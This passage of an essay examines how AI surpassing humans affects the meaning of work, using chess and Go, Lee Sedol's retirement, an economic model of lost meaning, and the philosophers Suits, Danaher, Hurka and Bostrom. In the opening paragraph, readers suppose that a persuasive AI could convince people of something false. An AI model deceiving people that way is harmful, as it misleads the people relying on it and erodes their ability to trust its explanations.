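Readers of the LessWrong post argued about what else might remain. One compared displaced mathematicians to people who hoped to be Mozart and found themselves Salieri, able only to appreciate the AI's work and perhaps explain it. Another answered that AI would soon explain it better too. Others replied that people may want an explanation from somebody whose intentions they know, and that a persuasive AI could convince them of something false. That is a reason to keep human experts, but it weakens if people learn how to check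 an AI's honesty.

Another reader asked the economist whether, if AI already solved every problem in some field, anyone would want to ban it and make the answers more expensive so that people could feel needed. The economist agreed that this would be hard to justify in a single field, since nobody in it would have spent decades on a problem expecting to contribute. But the economist feared that no interesting problems would be left in any field for grandchildren who still wanted to do something meaningful.

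People's sense that their work matters can also fall before anyone loses a job. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a public demonstration that a machine can do the work makes it less meaningful to the people who do it. Suppose a researcher has an alternative worth $100,000 but accepts $80,000 because the work's meaning is worth $20,000 to them. A machine that does the same work would cost $90,000 to build and run, so the laboratory keeps the researcher. After the developer demonstrates the machine, the meaning is worth only $5,000, so the researcher wants $95,000 to stay. The laboratory buys the machine for slightly less than that, and the developer makes a profit. But the work used to cost society $80,000, after allowing for the researcher's satisfaction, and now costs $90,000.

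AI proofs of famous theorems may have this effect on mathematicians whose problems no AI has worked on. Gans separates a machine's quality, which raises output, from publicity about it, which only weakens the human alternative. The calculation also assumes that pay adjusts fully. If the laboratory can't or won't raise the salary, the researcher bears part of the loss, and a survey of salaries would not detect it.

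### Chess and Go after the machines won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A free program on a phone now plays better than any person, yet the website Chess.com grew from 100 million registered members in December 2022 to 200 million in 2025. Not all registered members are active players, and much of the game's popularity is due to the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and the pandemic, but machines clearly haven't put people off. Barak writes on the blog Windows on Theory that chess is "actually thriving".

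Professional chess has grown less evenly. The number of grandmasters rose from 88 in 1972 to over 900 in 2005 and more than 1,700 in the early 2020s, but the title is for life, so the total was bound to rise. The world championship prize fund fell from $3 million in 1990, or about $7 million in 2024 dollars, to $2.5 million in 2024, partly because of disputes within chess. There seem to be no reliable counts of the people who make a living from the game. Probably only a few dozen live well on prize money, while many more teach, write or broadcast their games online. Online broadcasting barely existed as a living in 1997.

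Computers took longer to master the board game Go than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes a move AlphaGo made in the second game, which its engineers said a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. After seeing the move, Lee decided that the program was creative.

The best Go players still earn a lot, although programs play better than they do. Kwon (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, has won about 11 billion won (roughly $8 million) in prize money, passing Park Jeong-hwan as the highest career earner in Korean Go. In July 2026 he lost the opening game of a three-game match against KataGo, a freely available program, according to *Ten Years after Lee Sedol* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026). Human series wins against strong engines are rare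 enough to be news, as in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

Below the top level, the game looks weaker. Myongji University's plan to close South Korea's only department of Go studies drew protests from faculty and foreign supporters (Ko, 2022, *Korea's only university department teaching 'Go' faces closure*). The university told them that the share of Korean adults who play had fallen from 26% to 23%, and was 19% among people aged 20 to 35, according to a forum thread titled *Opinion Poll*. A court let the closure go ahead, and the university was to take no new students from 2025 (*Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says*). The university and the court cited falling interest and the university's finances, not AI. Young Koreans also had plenty of video games to play instead.

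A game's champion can win record prize money even as a university stops teaching the game, so prize money is a poor measure of how many people can make a living from an interest.

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, when he could still have earned a good living from it. He told Yeon (2026, *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*) that he had learned Go as an art, which shouldn't have a right answer, but that AI gave players an answer sheet to study. He had wanted to advance the game's technique and inspire others. Once he had to follow a machine, he felt that his profession had lost its meaning, and he calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He has since lectured, written, designed board games and appeared on television, but he is still looking for his main occupation. In October 2026 he was promoting a five-part series in which he tries jobs such as washing skyscraper windows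 (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*).

Lee kept the activity, the income and his understanding of the game. He lost the chance to show other players the way, which is a goal similar to being first or making a difference. His case is the best evidence that the companion claim can be true of someone to whom the economic claim doesn't apply.

Shin is evidence that it isn't true of everyone. He plays the same game for the same federation as Lee did, but has spent most of his career in a period when machines play better than people. Professionals now train daily with programs like KataGo and copy their moves instead of developing a style, and Shin matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. He may never have hoped for what Lee lost. If so, people who formed their ambitions before the machines arrived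 could lose the most. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, likewise writes of the existential challenges of "a transitional era".

### Why research differs from a game

Chess and Go survived partly because their moves have no use outside the game. Spectators pay to watch people compete, and few watch two programs play each other. DeepMind moved on from Go to problems in science, which Hassabis (2026) presents in *From games to biology and beyond* as the purpose its techniques were now ready for. Unlike a game, a new drug is valuable to people who don't care how it was found, and they would rather get it from a machine this year than wait ten years for a person to find it.

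A chess federation can therefore ban computers from the board without harming anyone else, while a ban in cancer research would lead to deaths. Barak argues on Windows on Theory that anybody who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot avoid results that AI found. Applications also matter in pure mathematics, though it may seem closer to chess. Avigad calls the claim that abstract questions are interesting in their own right "only a half-truth", since part of the appeal of mathematics is that it helps people think about science and engineering. Mathematics would lose some of that appeal if engineers simply asked an AI.

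This gives researchers a conflict that Lee never had. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that people fear losing their agency and purpose, and that cures don't relieve that fear. This seems to describe the fear accurately. But a biologist who entered the field to cure cancer should be glad if a machine does it, and one who is only disappointed has learned that being the person to do it mattered more than they had thought.

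Human competition is also easy to preserve in games. As Dean notes, Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. An amateur can find an opponent of equal strength, and either may win however good the programs get. Researchers can't be matched this way, because a theorem is either new or not. Officials can also search chess players for electronic devices and watch them for a few hours, but nobody can watch a mathematician through two years of work on a proof, so a prize for unaided human proofs would rely largely on trust.

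Researchers don't have to compete with machines. Avigad compares AI to a car, since drivers don't race against their cars, and thinks mathematicians should ask what they want to use AI for. This advice helps those who want a proof for some further purpose, but it is less help to those who wanted to do the proving themselves.

### Three philosophers on life after usefulness

Bernard Suits, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that the ideal life would consist entirely of playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers want to get the ball in the hole, but they accept rules against carrying it there because those rules make the game possible.

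Suits imagines a utopia in which machines supply every good and computers already hold all knowledge. One inhabitant builds houses by hand although nobody needs them, and another does science without looking up the answers. Suits considers both to be playing games. On this view, an amateur who proves theorems without AI is also playing a game, like someone solving a crossword, and the activity would be no less worthwhile for that. Suits accounts very well for the value of the activity itself, but he offers no substitute for making a difference, because nobody in his utopia lacks anything that another person could provide.

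John Danaher, an Irish philosopher and legal scholar, builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. But he worries that machines that do everything would cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, in science and politics as well as at work. He describes two ways people could respond. In the cyborg utopia, they merge with machines to keep up. In the virtual utopia, they accept their uselessness and find achievement in games and other invented worlds. He prefers the virtual utopia, partly because it would leave people free to choose among many ways of living. He considers achievements there real because their value comes from the difficulty and skill involved, not from what they produce.

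The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives the main reason to doubt this in his essay "Games and the Good" (2006). He agrees with Suits that overcoming difficulty is valuable in itself. But of two equally difficult achievements, the one with the more worthwhile goal seems better. Finding a vaccine is better than finding the last word of a crossword, even if both took the same skill. If Hurka is right, a researcher who moves to games keeps only part of what made research good. A pure mathematician may lose little, but a biologist could lose most of it.

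Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), considers a world even more advanced than Danaher's. Besides machines doing people's jobs, a pill could replace exercise, and a device could put an education straight into someone's brain. Even understanding, which today's AI leaves people to acquire for themselves, would no longer require study, and people would have no practical reason to make an effort at anything. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could have intense pleasure, rich experience and activities they enjoy for their own sake, and could set themselves artificial purposes, as people do when they play games. They could also keep purposes that come from other people and from tradition. For example, a machine can't honour someone's grandmother for them, and a friend may want a poem that only they can write.

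That last source of purpose is a better answer than games to the worry about mattering, because it depends on the person rather than the quality of the product. It suits a poet or a teacher more than a topologist. A friend might love a proof because of who wrote it, but most theorems have no such reader.

Like Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, all three philosophers argue in some form that people can find the goods of work elsewhere. Scripter examines this common reply. It is weakest for a 55-year-old mathematician who has already given thirty years to one of those goods.

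Suits himself doubted whether people could bear utopia. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines that the house-builders and scientists come to feel that their lives are worthless if they are only playing. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. They call the computers enemies of humanity and outlaw them, and eventually everyone forgets that carpentry and science were ever games. He wrote this almost fifty years before mathematicians began to propose limits on AI in their departments. The mathematicians would reply, fairly, that many of their problems were still unsolved when the machines arrived.
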